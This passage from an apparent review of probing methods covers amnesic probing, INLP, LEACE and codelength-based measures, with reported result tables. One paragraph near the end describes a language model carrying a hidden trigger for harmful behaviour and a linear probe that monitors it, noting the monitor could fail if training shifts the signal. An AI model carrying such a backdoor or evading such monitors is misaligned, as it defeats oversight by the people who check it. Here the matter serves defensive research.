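3. They compared each probe's prediction with the correct number, computed how the probe's error depended on the activations, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced it.
4. They let the network read the rest of the sentence.

The test set has 41 sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, in which random words of the same grammatical kind replace the originals. The push raised the network's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the originals and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had scored "suggest" slightly above "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75). After the push, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69. The network's predictions for other words barely changed.

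Giulianelli and colleagues call the increase large, although it amounts to three more sentences out of 41 and 18 more out of 369. Since they supplied the correct grammatical number themselves, the experiment tests whether the choice of verb depends on the directions the probes found. It seems to, because a change in an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to favour the right verb.

A probe can also recover information that doesn't help the network predict correctly. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained an LSTM to restore missing suffixes in Basque, where the right suffix depends on agreement. Probes largely recovered the information needed for the right suffix even on words where the network predicted the wrong one. The probes were MLPs with two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of this information rather than read it from the LSTM's representations.

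### Training tasks in which a property cannot help

For most real tasks, nobody knows which properties a network needs. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, avoided this problem by building training sets in which a given property could not help. Their task was natural language inference, where the network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is the same in all of these pairs, so it can't help the network tell the three answers apart. They built two more sets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

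They trained four kinds of sentence encoder on each set. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equal-sized random samples of MultiNLI, in which the property varied. Then they probed the sentence vectors with an MLP, using Conneau and colleagues' tasks. No word that carries the property occurred in both the training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising such words. The table gives the probes' accuracy; guessing gets 50%.

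| Encoder | Tense: varied | Constant | Subject number: varied | Constant | Object number: varied | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum state | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

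Holding the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Much of what the probes found came from the word vectors, which Ravichander and colleagues had initialised with GloVe. When they started from random vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy on tense for the averaging LSTM fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random word vectors, the probes did about as well on the encoders that couldn't use the property as on the others.

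These sets stop the property from being a clue to the answer, but they don't remove every reason for a network to represent it. For example, a sentence with a singular subject may still have a plural object. The sets are also imperfect, because Ravichander and colleagues sorted the pairs with a parser and simple rules that agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 88% to 89% of the time.

Their second experiment removes these doubts by using an artificial language. The premise and the hypothesis are strings of the letters a, b and c that start with a or b, and the premise implies the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. The probe has to say whether a string contains a c. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the c's in four ways:

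- at random, into half of the strings;
- into every premise that starts with a, which says nothing about the answer;
- into every premise and hypothesis that starts with a, which gives a partial clue;
- into both strings whenever the premise implies the hypothesis, which gives the answer away.

In all four cases the probe detected c well above chance, including the first, where c is pure noise. The argument about lossless representations predicts this, since nothing in the task forced the network to discard any of its input. Reducing the number of hidden units seems to force it to discard some, since the probe's accuracy fell while accuracy on the main task held steady. Making the probe larger did not consistently improve its accuracy.

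In the fourth case, the network could solve the task by comparing first letters or by looking for c, and detecting c with a probe doesn't show which method the network uses. Ravichander and colleagues recommend intervening on the representation to answer questions like this.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, left the network as it was and deleted the property from its vectors. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once its vectors no longer contain part of speech. They deleted properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel and others had developed for removing bias from models:

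1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses. If the property has two values and the classifier's weight vector is w, each vector h becomes h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the result is (1, −1), and its product with w is zero. A property with 41 labels has 41 weight vectors, and the projection removes all of them at once.
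3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. It usually still predicts the property to some extent, from other directions, so project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the projected vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Removing any information from a vector might hurt performance, so Elazar and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions. If this hurts performance as much as removing the property does, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. In the second, they restored the property by attaching a small learned vector for the correct label to each projected vector, then retrained the word-prediction layer. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain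 the damage. They call this a selectivity control, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which they considered unsuitable here.

The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, in per cent. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly in the data for the first three properties and 94.0% for the others.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after removal | After random removal | With labels given back |
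|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

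Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, part of speech and named entities matter for word prediction and that phrase boundaries don't, although a probe predicts phrase boundaries accurately. The case for dependency labels is weak, because removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors ruins the predictions whether or not those directions have anything to do with syntax. Restoring the labels brings word-prediction accuracy back to only 73.8%, whereas adding labels to intact vectors gives 97% to 98%.

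They also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance for the task. The rank correlation over the six properties is about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. This result has become a standard reason to distrust probes, but six properties are too few to support much. Even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. The result also depends on how probe accuracy is measured. A probe for named entities scores 93.5%, the highest of the six, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%. When the properties are ranked by how far the probe beats that guess, the correlation with the drop in word prediction is 0.77. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for the paper's claim, because the probes beat the guess by about 25 points and removing the property did not hurt word prediction.

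### Masked words and earlier layers

In those experiments, the input included the word BERT had to predict, whereas in training a mask replaces that word. Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with masks, where BERT predicted 57% to 58% of words correctly before anything was removed. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy to 33.3%, while removing random directions cut it to 54.6%. Removing phrase boundary information now lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than removing random directions did. The test for dependency labels was uninformative because it removed 820 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions.

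When the word to be predicted was masked, removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT mostly on function words. Its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. It started to predict "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". These errors make the result easier to believe, because without part-of-speech information BERT should be unable to tell that a word has to be a conjunction.

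They also removed the property at earlier layers and let the later ones run as usual. When BERT could see the word, removing part of speech hurt most at layer 11 of 12, although linear probes read it with over 80% accuracy from every layer. When the word was masked, removal hurt most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Voita and Titov's codelength or Hewitt and colleagues' conditional information would compare layers by how readily a probe can read the property, which differs from how much removing it hurts the model.

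### Probes that lean on the wrong features

INLP removes whatever direction its classifier uses, and a classifier trained on one property may rely partly on others. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when some features predict the property perfectly and a linear classifier needs no others. Their proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example.

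Suppose that each person's vector has two numbers, x for gender and y for profession, as in their illustration, and consider four people.

| Person | Gender label | (x, y) | After removing the slanted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | + | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| 3 | − | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | − | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The sign of x gives everyone's gender, so the ideal boundary is x = 0, with a margin of 1. But the boundary x + y = 0 also classifies everyone correctly and has a margin of 1.41, so maximizing the margin selects it. Profession gets a weight because it matches gender for persons 1 and 3, who are closest to x = 0. Removing the direction (1, 1) turns every y into (y − x)/2. A profession classifier that uses only the sign of y did not depend on gender before the removal. Afterwards its input depends on gender, and it can no longer classify persons 1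 and 3.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, using classifiers trained on data where the unwanted property never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". The classifier still worked when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data used for INLP, but its accuracy fell to chance at every higher level of correlation. On two collections of tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from each drop that the classifier used the property.

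This is a serious objection to simply deleting a property and looking for a drop in accuracy. Elazar and colleagues' second control offers some protection. If INLP had removed the information about contradiction that the classifier used, giving back the negation label would restore only as much accuracy as the correlation between negation and contradiction allows. For BERT and the 12 part-of-speech tags, giving back the labels restored all the lost accuracy. This result is less reassuring because Elazar and colleagues had to retrain the word-prediction layer for this control, and a retrained layer can learn to use remaining information that the original layer did not use.

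### The smallest linear erasure

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a replacement for INLP that needs no trained classifier and removes far less from the vectors. The method is based on a theorem that no linear classifier can predict a property better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean vector. The "if" direction has a short proof. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean, so if all the means are equal, the classifier does no better than one that gives the same answer for every input. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the vectors then have zero usable information about the property for a linear classifier.

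So it is enough to make the class means coincide, and there are many ways of doing that. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, and W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For the four people above, the gender class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which differ only in x, so LEACE leaves every y unchanged.

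To erase a property with k classes, LEACE needs to remove at most k − 1 directions. With 18 part-of-speech tags, it reduced the rank of BERT's vectors by 17. INLP reduced it by 360 after 20 rounds and still left the tags partly readable. When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing with LEACE at each layer, BERT's word predictions barely changed until layer 8 and worsened most at layer 11. With INLP they worsened most at layer 6, presumably because INLP had also removed other information.

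They then erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models from 2023. Starting at the first layer, they fitted each erasure to vectors already changed by the earlier erasures. For comparison, they also erased random directions and tried SAL, an earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte of text.

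| Model | Intact | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues read this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. They attribute the extra loss under SAL to collateral damage and note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the effect. Some of their LEACE figures have the same problem. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a model that uses only token frequencies and ignores context. Removing part of speech shouldn't hurt prediction more than removing all context, so some of the damage must have another cause. This problem doesn't arise for LLaMA.

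Kumar and colleagues' objection also applies in part to LEACE. If most of the women in a dataset are nurses, the class means for gender also differ along profession, and equalising them removes some information about profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that a later method, SPLINCE, equalises the means while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the labels of the main task. SPLINCE therefore requires the researcher to specify in advance what information to preserve.

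### Amnesic probing repeated

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the 2020 experiments on BERT using INLP, LEACE and mean projection. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the mean of that label's vectors to the mean of all the others. They could repeat only the three tests for dependency labels and part of speech, because the data for the other tests were no longer available. Each cell gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after the targeted removal, then after random removal of the same size. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.1% correctly.

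| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, as published in 2020 | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the repeat, INLP failed the random-direction control for dependency labels and for the detailed tags, because removing random directions did more harm than removing the property. This reverses the published result for the detailed tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the change to random factors in INLP's training, which determine how many rounds it needs. This time it removed 765 directions for the detailed tags instead of 585.

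Mean projection and LEACE passed the control for all three properties, and giving the labels back restored BERT's accuracy to nearly 97%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing works when the removal is precise. The 2020 claim that BERT uses dependency labels therefore still holds, but the effect shrinks from 87 points to 7 with LEACE. The most important property also changes, from dependency labels with INLP to detailed tags, by a wide margin, with the two newer methods.

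Of the two newer methods, mean projection lowers BERT's accuracy by 14.6 points when used to remove dependency labels, twice as much as LEACE, even though a new probe recovers the labels with only 14.3% accuracy after either method. If Belrose and colleagues' argument about SAL also applies here, the difference comes from damage mean projection does to the representation beyond removing the labels.

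Passing the control is also weaker evidence than it was with INLP. Removing 41 random directions out of 768 lowers BERT's score by less than half a point, and removing almost any directions that carry real information would lower it more. A stricter control would remove directions that account for as much of the variation in the vectors as the targeted ones do. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs, though they say repeated runs gave similar results.

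After removal, a probe still achieves 14.3% accuracy, above the 11.4% from guessing the most common label. This doesn't contradict the proof of perfect erasure, which covers the loss on the data used to fit the eraser, while the probe is tested on new data. The proof also doesn't cover accuracy. The linear reader of two bits and their XOR, for example, was right three times out of four with no usable information.

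### When nothing happens

Interpreting a drop in performance requires controls, and interpreting the absence of a drop is even harder. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance doesn't show that the information is unused, because redundant representations or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour.

Suppose a network stores the subject's number in two places, u and v, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and chooses the plural verb if u + v is positive. Setting either one to zero changes none of its choices, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. But setting both to zero leaves the network with no information about which verb form to choose.

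If u and v are directions in the same vector, INLP and LEACE remove both, because both are linearly readable. The difficulty arises when the second copy is elsewhere, such as in the vector of another word that a later layer uses. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible. Probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal, so those layers had rebuilt most of the information. Erasing a property from every layer at once, as Belrose and colleagues did, prevents later layers from restoring it this way but creates more opportunities for collateral damage to build up.

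The information can also survive in the vector in a form that no linear classifier can detect. The XOR of two bits is the extreme case. Both labels have the same mean, (½, ½), so LEACE would change nothing, but the next layer can compute the XOR with a couple of ReLUs. This matters less at BERT's last layer, because the next layer is the word-prediction layer, which Elazar and colleagues treat as linear. At earlier layers, a null effect of linear erasure could mean that the network extracts the property non-linearly. Elazar and colleagues are therefore wrong, at least for linear probes, to say that the model cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance.

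Non-linear erasure is possible in some cases. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a learned projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors similar across classes. The method runs LEACE first, because matching the distributions approximately can leave linear traces. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general solution exists. They point out that a vector could in principle contain a property in encrypted form, and that removing it without harming the rest would require decrypting it.

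A null result may apply only to the layer and input tested. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer had no effect on its predictions when the word was visible, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information earlier. When the word was masked, removing the information from the middle layers did hurt predictions, most at layers 5 and 7 for the start of a phrase and at layer 6 for the end.

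### How reviews rank the evidence

Barez and colleagues rank probing below causal tests. They call the claim that a probe can decode a property coarse and correlational, and they don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. They cite Yonatan Belinkov's earlier review, *Probing Classifiers*, for the point that high probe accuracy doesn't imply causal relevance. They note that a probe may decode information that no later layer uses, or may detect something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

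They recommend probes for generating hypotheses, comparing layers and checking whether a network's vectors contain sensitive information, and they recommend a causal experiment before anyone claims that a network uses a property. Besides deletion, they describe activation patching. The researcher runs the network on an input that has the property and on one that lacks it, then replaces the part of the second run's vector that the probe reads with the same part from the first run. If the second output shifts towards the property, the copied part contains information that the network uses. Deletion tests whether the network needs the information, while patching, like Giulianelli and colleagues' push, tests whether the information is enough to change the output. Patching also needs a rule, called an alignment map, for which part of the vector to copy, and researchers disagree about how flexible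 this rule may be.

Patching can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that an intervention may affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They treat a successful intervention as evidence of causal influence but don't call it an explanation.

Correlation is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring a model for harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a language model with a hidden trigger that made it switch to harmful behaviour. A linear probe trained without examples of the trigger or the behaviour separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Monitoring such a model requires a signal that appears whenever the behaviour does, whether or not the model uses that signal. But a signal the model doesn't rely on could disappear after further training while the behaviour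 stays the same, so causal use still affects how long the monitor can be trusted.

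## When the measures rank the same representations differently

A causal experiment tests whether a network uses a property. Researchers more often want to know which of two layers or networks represents a property better, and they usually compare probe scores to find out. Published results include accuracy, selectivity and codelength for a few representations, and these measures often rank the representations differently.

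### ELMo's two recurrent layers

Hewitt and Liang probed a pretrained ELMo for part of speech on Penn Treebank text, and Voita and Titov did the same with the same model and text. The last two rows of the table give Voita and Titov's codelength for the random tags minus their codelength for the real ones.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (%) | 97.2 | 96.6 | layer 1 |
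| Accuracy, MLP with one hidden layer (%) | 97.3 | 97.0 | layer 1 |
| Variational codelength, real tags (kbits) | 85 | 103 | layer 1 |
| Online codelength, real tags (kbits) | 96 | 115 | layer 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | layer 2 |
| Selectivity, MLP with one hidden layer | 4.5 | 8.8 | layer 2 |
| Variational gap, random minus real (kbits) | 385 | 509 | layer 2 |
| Online gap, random minus real (kbits) | 419 | 602 | layer 2 |

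Layer 1 does better on every measure that uses only the real tags, and layer 2 does better on every measure that compares them with random ones, whether the measure is based on accuracy or code length. Moving from layer 1 to layer 2 lowers the linear probe's accuracy by 0.6 points on the real tags and 6.0 points on the random ones. It lengthens the variational code by 18 kbits for the real tags and 142 kbits for the random ones. The changes are larger for the random tags because a word's identity is harder to read from layer 2.

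Accuracy measures how well this probe tags new text from a layer after training on 39,832 sentences. The codelength of the real tags also reflects how hard the tagging is to learn. Selectivity and the gap in codelength measure how much easier the real tags are to learn than arbitrary labels. Suppose one layer's vectors contain a word's tag and its identity, while another's contain only the tag. A probe could tag equally well from both, but its selectivity would be much higher on the second layer, because it couldn't look up each word's random label there. The higher selectivity gives more assurance that the probe didn't reach its score by storing a tag for each word, but it doesn't mean that the second layer encodes part of speech better.

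Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes tag slightly better on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2 because layer 1 is closer to the word-level vectors, which makes word identity easier to use. With a linear probe, layer 2 is barely better for tagging than the untrained recurrent network but much more selective, so they concluded that probes on layer 2 must rely on something ELMo learned.

Codelength can't rule out their explanation, because storing a tag for each word also takes fewer bits at layer 1. The conditional probing of Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues halved layer 1's lead, which partly supports the explanation. But the lead was only a few hundredths of a bit to begin with.

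On dependency edges, whether layer 1 or layer 2 is more selective depends on the probe. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective for every probe on both tasks, but in their own dependency edge results, the bilinear probe is slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2), as well as more accurate (89.7 against 84.5). The MLP is also more accurate on layer 1 (92.5 against 89.5), but it is less selective there (−1.0 against 1.4).

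For Voita and Titov's MLP, the random seed changed which layer ranked higher by accuracy, but not which ranked higher by codelength. With the linear probe, layer 1 leads by 0.6 points, which is more than the MLP's differences between the layers, and Hewitt and Liang cite three earlier studies in which probes also tagged better from layer 1. Codelength is the more repeatable measure, but a repeatable measure can still be the wrong one for the question. Voita and Titov say that nobody knows the true order of these two layers in advance.

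### Trained and untrained networks

It seems obvious that a probing measure should rank a trained network above an untrained one. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word-level layer with random orthonormal matrices and kept the trained word-level vectors. They probed this network and the original ELMo on seven tasks. The probe received only the vectors of the words being labeled, pooled them, and passed the result to an MLP.

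The table covers four of the tasks. Constituent labelling means identifying the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase. Relation classification means identifying the relation between two nouns, such as that between a healer and the herbs he uses. Coreference means deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Each cell gives the result for the trained network first and the untrained one second. Layer 0 is the same in both.

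| Task | Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational (kbits) | Online (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0 | 91.3 | 483 | 462 |
| | 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| | 2 | 97.5 / 95.7 | 252 / 273 | 216 / 294 |
| Constituents | 0 | 75.9 | 1,181 | 1,149 |
| | 1 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| | 2 | 85.1 / 77.6 | 719 / 875 | 680 / 1,074 |
| Relations | 0 | 55.8 | 11.5 | 15.9 |
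| | 1 | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 11.8 |
| | 2 | 77.0 / 68.9 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 8.6 / 11.7 |
| Coreference | 0 | 89.9 | 57.4 | 60 |
| | 1 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 |
| | 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

Voita and Titov present codelength as showing a large difference between trained and untrained networks where accuracy shows a small one. For tagging at layer 1, the untrained network's online code is 53% longer, while its accuracy is only 2.1 points lower. The accuracy gap looks small mainly because both accuracies are close to 100%. The untrained network's error rate is nearly twice as high, at 4.3% against 2.2%. For constituents, its online code is 90% longer and it makes 65% more errors, so neither codelength nor error rate consistently gives the larger gap.

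They also say that the untrained network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one, measured by how much the compression ratio improves on layer 0's. But for tagging with the variational code, the ratio rises from 23.4 at layer 0 to 54.0 at layer 1 with training and to 41.4 without it, so the untrained network gets 59% of the improvement. In codelength, the untrained network saves 210 kbits between the two layers and the trained one saves 274. With the online code, the savings are 168 and 270. Much of what context adds to tagging seems to come from mixing neighbouring words into the vector, which random weights can do.

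The pruned probes are also similar in size. For tagging at layer 1, the trained network's probe keeps 42 and 172 hidden units, and the untrained network's probe keeps 50 and 228. Random tags, by contrast, need a probe with about seven times as many weights as real tags do. The extra bits for the untrained network therefore probably come more from worse predictions than from a more complicated rule.

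Coreference at layer 2 is an exception to Voita and Titov's statement that the untrained network's codes are longer. The variational code is 54.3 kbits for the untrained network and 56.8 for the trained one, although the trained network has higher accuracy and a shorter online code. The variational probe may be the cause. On the trained layer 2 it reached only 90.3% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for the standard probe, so it seems to have missed information that the standard probe found. On the untrained layer, both probes were about 90.4% accurate.

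Every valid code gives an upper limit on the shortest possible description, so one could reasonably take the shorter of the two codes for each network. The trained layer then gets 55 kbits and the untrained one 54.3, which is almost a tie. Voita and Titov cited the agreement between their codes as evidence that codelength is reliable, but here the codes rank the two networks in opposite order.

In the same results, the measures also rank layers 1 and 2 of the trained network differently. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks, which is true of the variational code. But the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 for relations (8.6 against 8.8) and named entities (26 against 27), and accuracy is higher at layer 2 for both tasks.

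### The amount of labelled data

The gap that Zhang and Bowman found between trained and untrained networks depended on how many labelled examples the probe received. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, build their comparison of representations around this dependence. They train a probe on n labelled examples, measure its expected loss L(n) on new data, and plot L(n) against n to get what they call the loss-data curve.

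This curve gives several of the earlier measures. The curve's height at training size n is the probe's loss at that size. As n grows without limit, the entropy of the labels minus this height approaches the mutual information if the probe family is flexible enough, or the V-information if the family is limited. The online codelength is the area under the curve from zero to n.

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a loss ε that counts as solving the task and measure what it costs to reach it:

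- The ε sample complexity is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε.
- The surplus description length (SDL) is the sum over all n of max(0, L(n) − ε), the area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε.

They illustrate the problem with a hidden parity rule. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label says whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is the raw string. Another is a single bit that usually equals the label. Suppose d is 100 and the single bit is wrong one time in ten. Someone who relies on that bit has a loss of 0.47 bits per label from the start and never improves. Someone with the raw strings can only guess until they have seen about 100 examples, which are enough to work out the rule, and then makes no mistakes. The table gives approximate values.

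| Measure | Noisy label | Raw string | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 50 examples (bits) | 0.47 | 1 | noisy label |
| Loss after 1,000 examples | 0.47 | 0 | raw string |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.53 | 1 | raw string |
| Codelength of 50 labels (bits) | 23 | 50 | noisy label |
| Codelength of 1,000 labels | 469 | 100 | raw string |
| SDL, ε = 0.1 (bits) | infinite | 90 | raw string |
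| SDL, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 50 | noisy label |

The rankings by loss and by codelength both change as the dataset grows, with the codelength ranking changing later, at about 213 examples. SDL doesn't depend on dataset size, but the last two rows show that it depends on ε. Whitney and colleagues have replaced the choice of dataset size with the choice of ε, which is easier to defend because people who need a classifier usually know how good it has to be, whereas the size of a probing dataset is often accidental. For research benchmarks, they suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data.

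The paper that introduced surplus description length (SDL) first defines it with ε equal to the uncertainty that no predictor could remove. It says that this keeps SDL bounded, but SDL can still grow without limit. When someone learns a coin's bias with the add-½ rule that Grünwald and Roos describe, the loss above ε shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of flips. The surplus adds up to about 5 bits over the first thousand flips and 10 over the first million. To guarantee a finite SDL, ε has to be higher than the loss that the probe approaches, which the paper's general definition allows.

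They then ran two experiments with ε = 0.1. In one, an MLP classified handwritten digits (MNIST) from three representations: the last hidden layer of a small network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and the eight-number code of an autoencoder trained on the digits. The other repeated Voita and Titov's tagging experiment on ELMo. Losses and codelengths are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The "small" columns use 60 digits or 461 words, and the "large" columns use 31,936 digits or 474,838 words.

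| Representation | Loss, small | Codelength, small | Loss, large | Codelength, large | SDL | ε sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 0.88 | 123 | 0.05 | 2,165 | 261 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 147 | 0.10 | 5,002 | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 94 | 0.13 | 4,898 | > 1,705 | > 31,936 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 | > 40,883 | > 474,838 |
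| ELMo layer 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

With 60 digits, the autoencoder has the lowest loss and the shortest code. With 31,936 digits, it has the highest loss, and the photograph network is best on every measure. SDL and sample complexity give only lower limits at the small size, because no representation reaches a loss of 0.1. Whitney and colleagues consider this an advantage, because researchers then know that the dataset is too small for a verdict. Even at the large size, SDL can't rank raw pixels against the autoencoder, because the autoencoder's lower limit of 1,705 is below the pixels' 1,837.

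The ELMo result is less dramatic than Whitney and colleagues suggest. The layer with the shortest codelength changes from layer 0 to layer 1 between the two dataset sizes, but layer 1 has the lowest loss at both. Layer 1 beats layer 2 on every measure at the large size, and on loss and codelength at the small size. Varying the amount of data therefore doesn't explain why accuracy and selectivity disagreed about layers 1 and 2.

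SDL makes the difference between layers 1 and 2 look larger than codelength does. Layer 2's codelength is 24% longer than layer 1's, but its SDL is 2.6 times as large. Layer 1 ends with a loss of 0.08 and layer 2 with 0.09, both just below the threshold, so SDL leaves out most of the loss they share. At ε = 0.085, layer 2 would not have reached the threshold with this much data.

Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures depend on the probe and how it learns, and they suggest combining several learning procedures in future work. They also accept that loss at a fixed dataset size is a reasonable choice when there will never be more data, and that mutual information is reasonable when labels are free and unlimited.

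### Accuracy near the ceiling

For some properties, probe accuracy is now too close to 100% to rank representations. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code, at different points in its training. For each of 164 Python elements, such as the `for` loop, Wilam trained a linear probe on one layer. The probe had to distinguish prompts where the element has its normal function from prompts where the same word appears elsewhere, such as in a comment.

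Median accuracy rose from 0.653 on the untrained model to 0.998 at the first saved checkpoint, after 4.19 billion tokens of training, and was 0.999 at the end, after about 2 trillion. At each trained checkpoint that Wilam probed, at least 145 of the 164 elements scored 0.99 or more. On a harder task, telling a `for` loop from the `for` inside a list comprehension, the median was 0.999 from the first checkpoint on.

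Wilam concludes that accuracy can't rank the model's 24 layers or its 61 recorded checkpoints. The evidence is good for the checkpoints but thinner for the layers, because the probes read only one layer, at four points in training. The probes' median margin, the distance of a new example from the decision boundary, did change, however, rising from 13.8 at the first checkpoint to 16.5 and then falling to 14.8.

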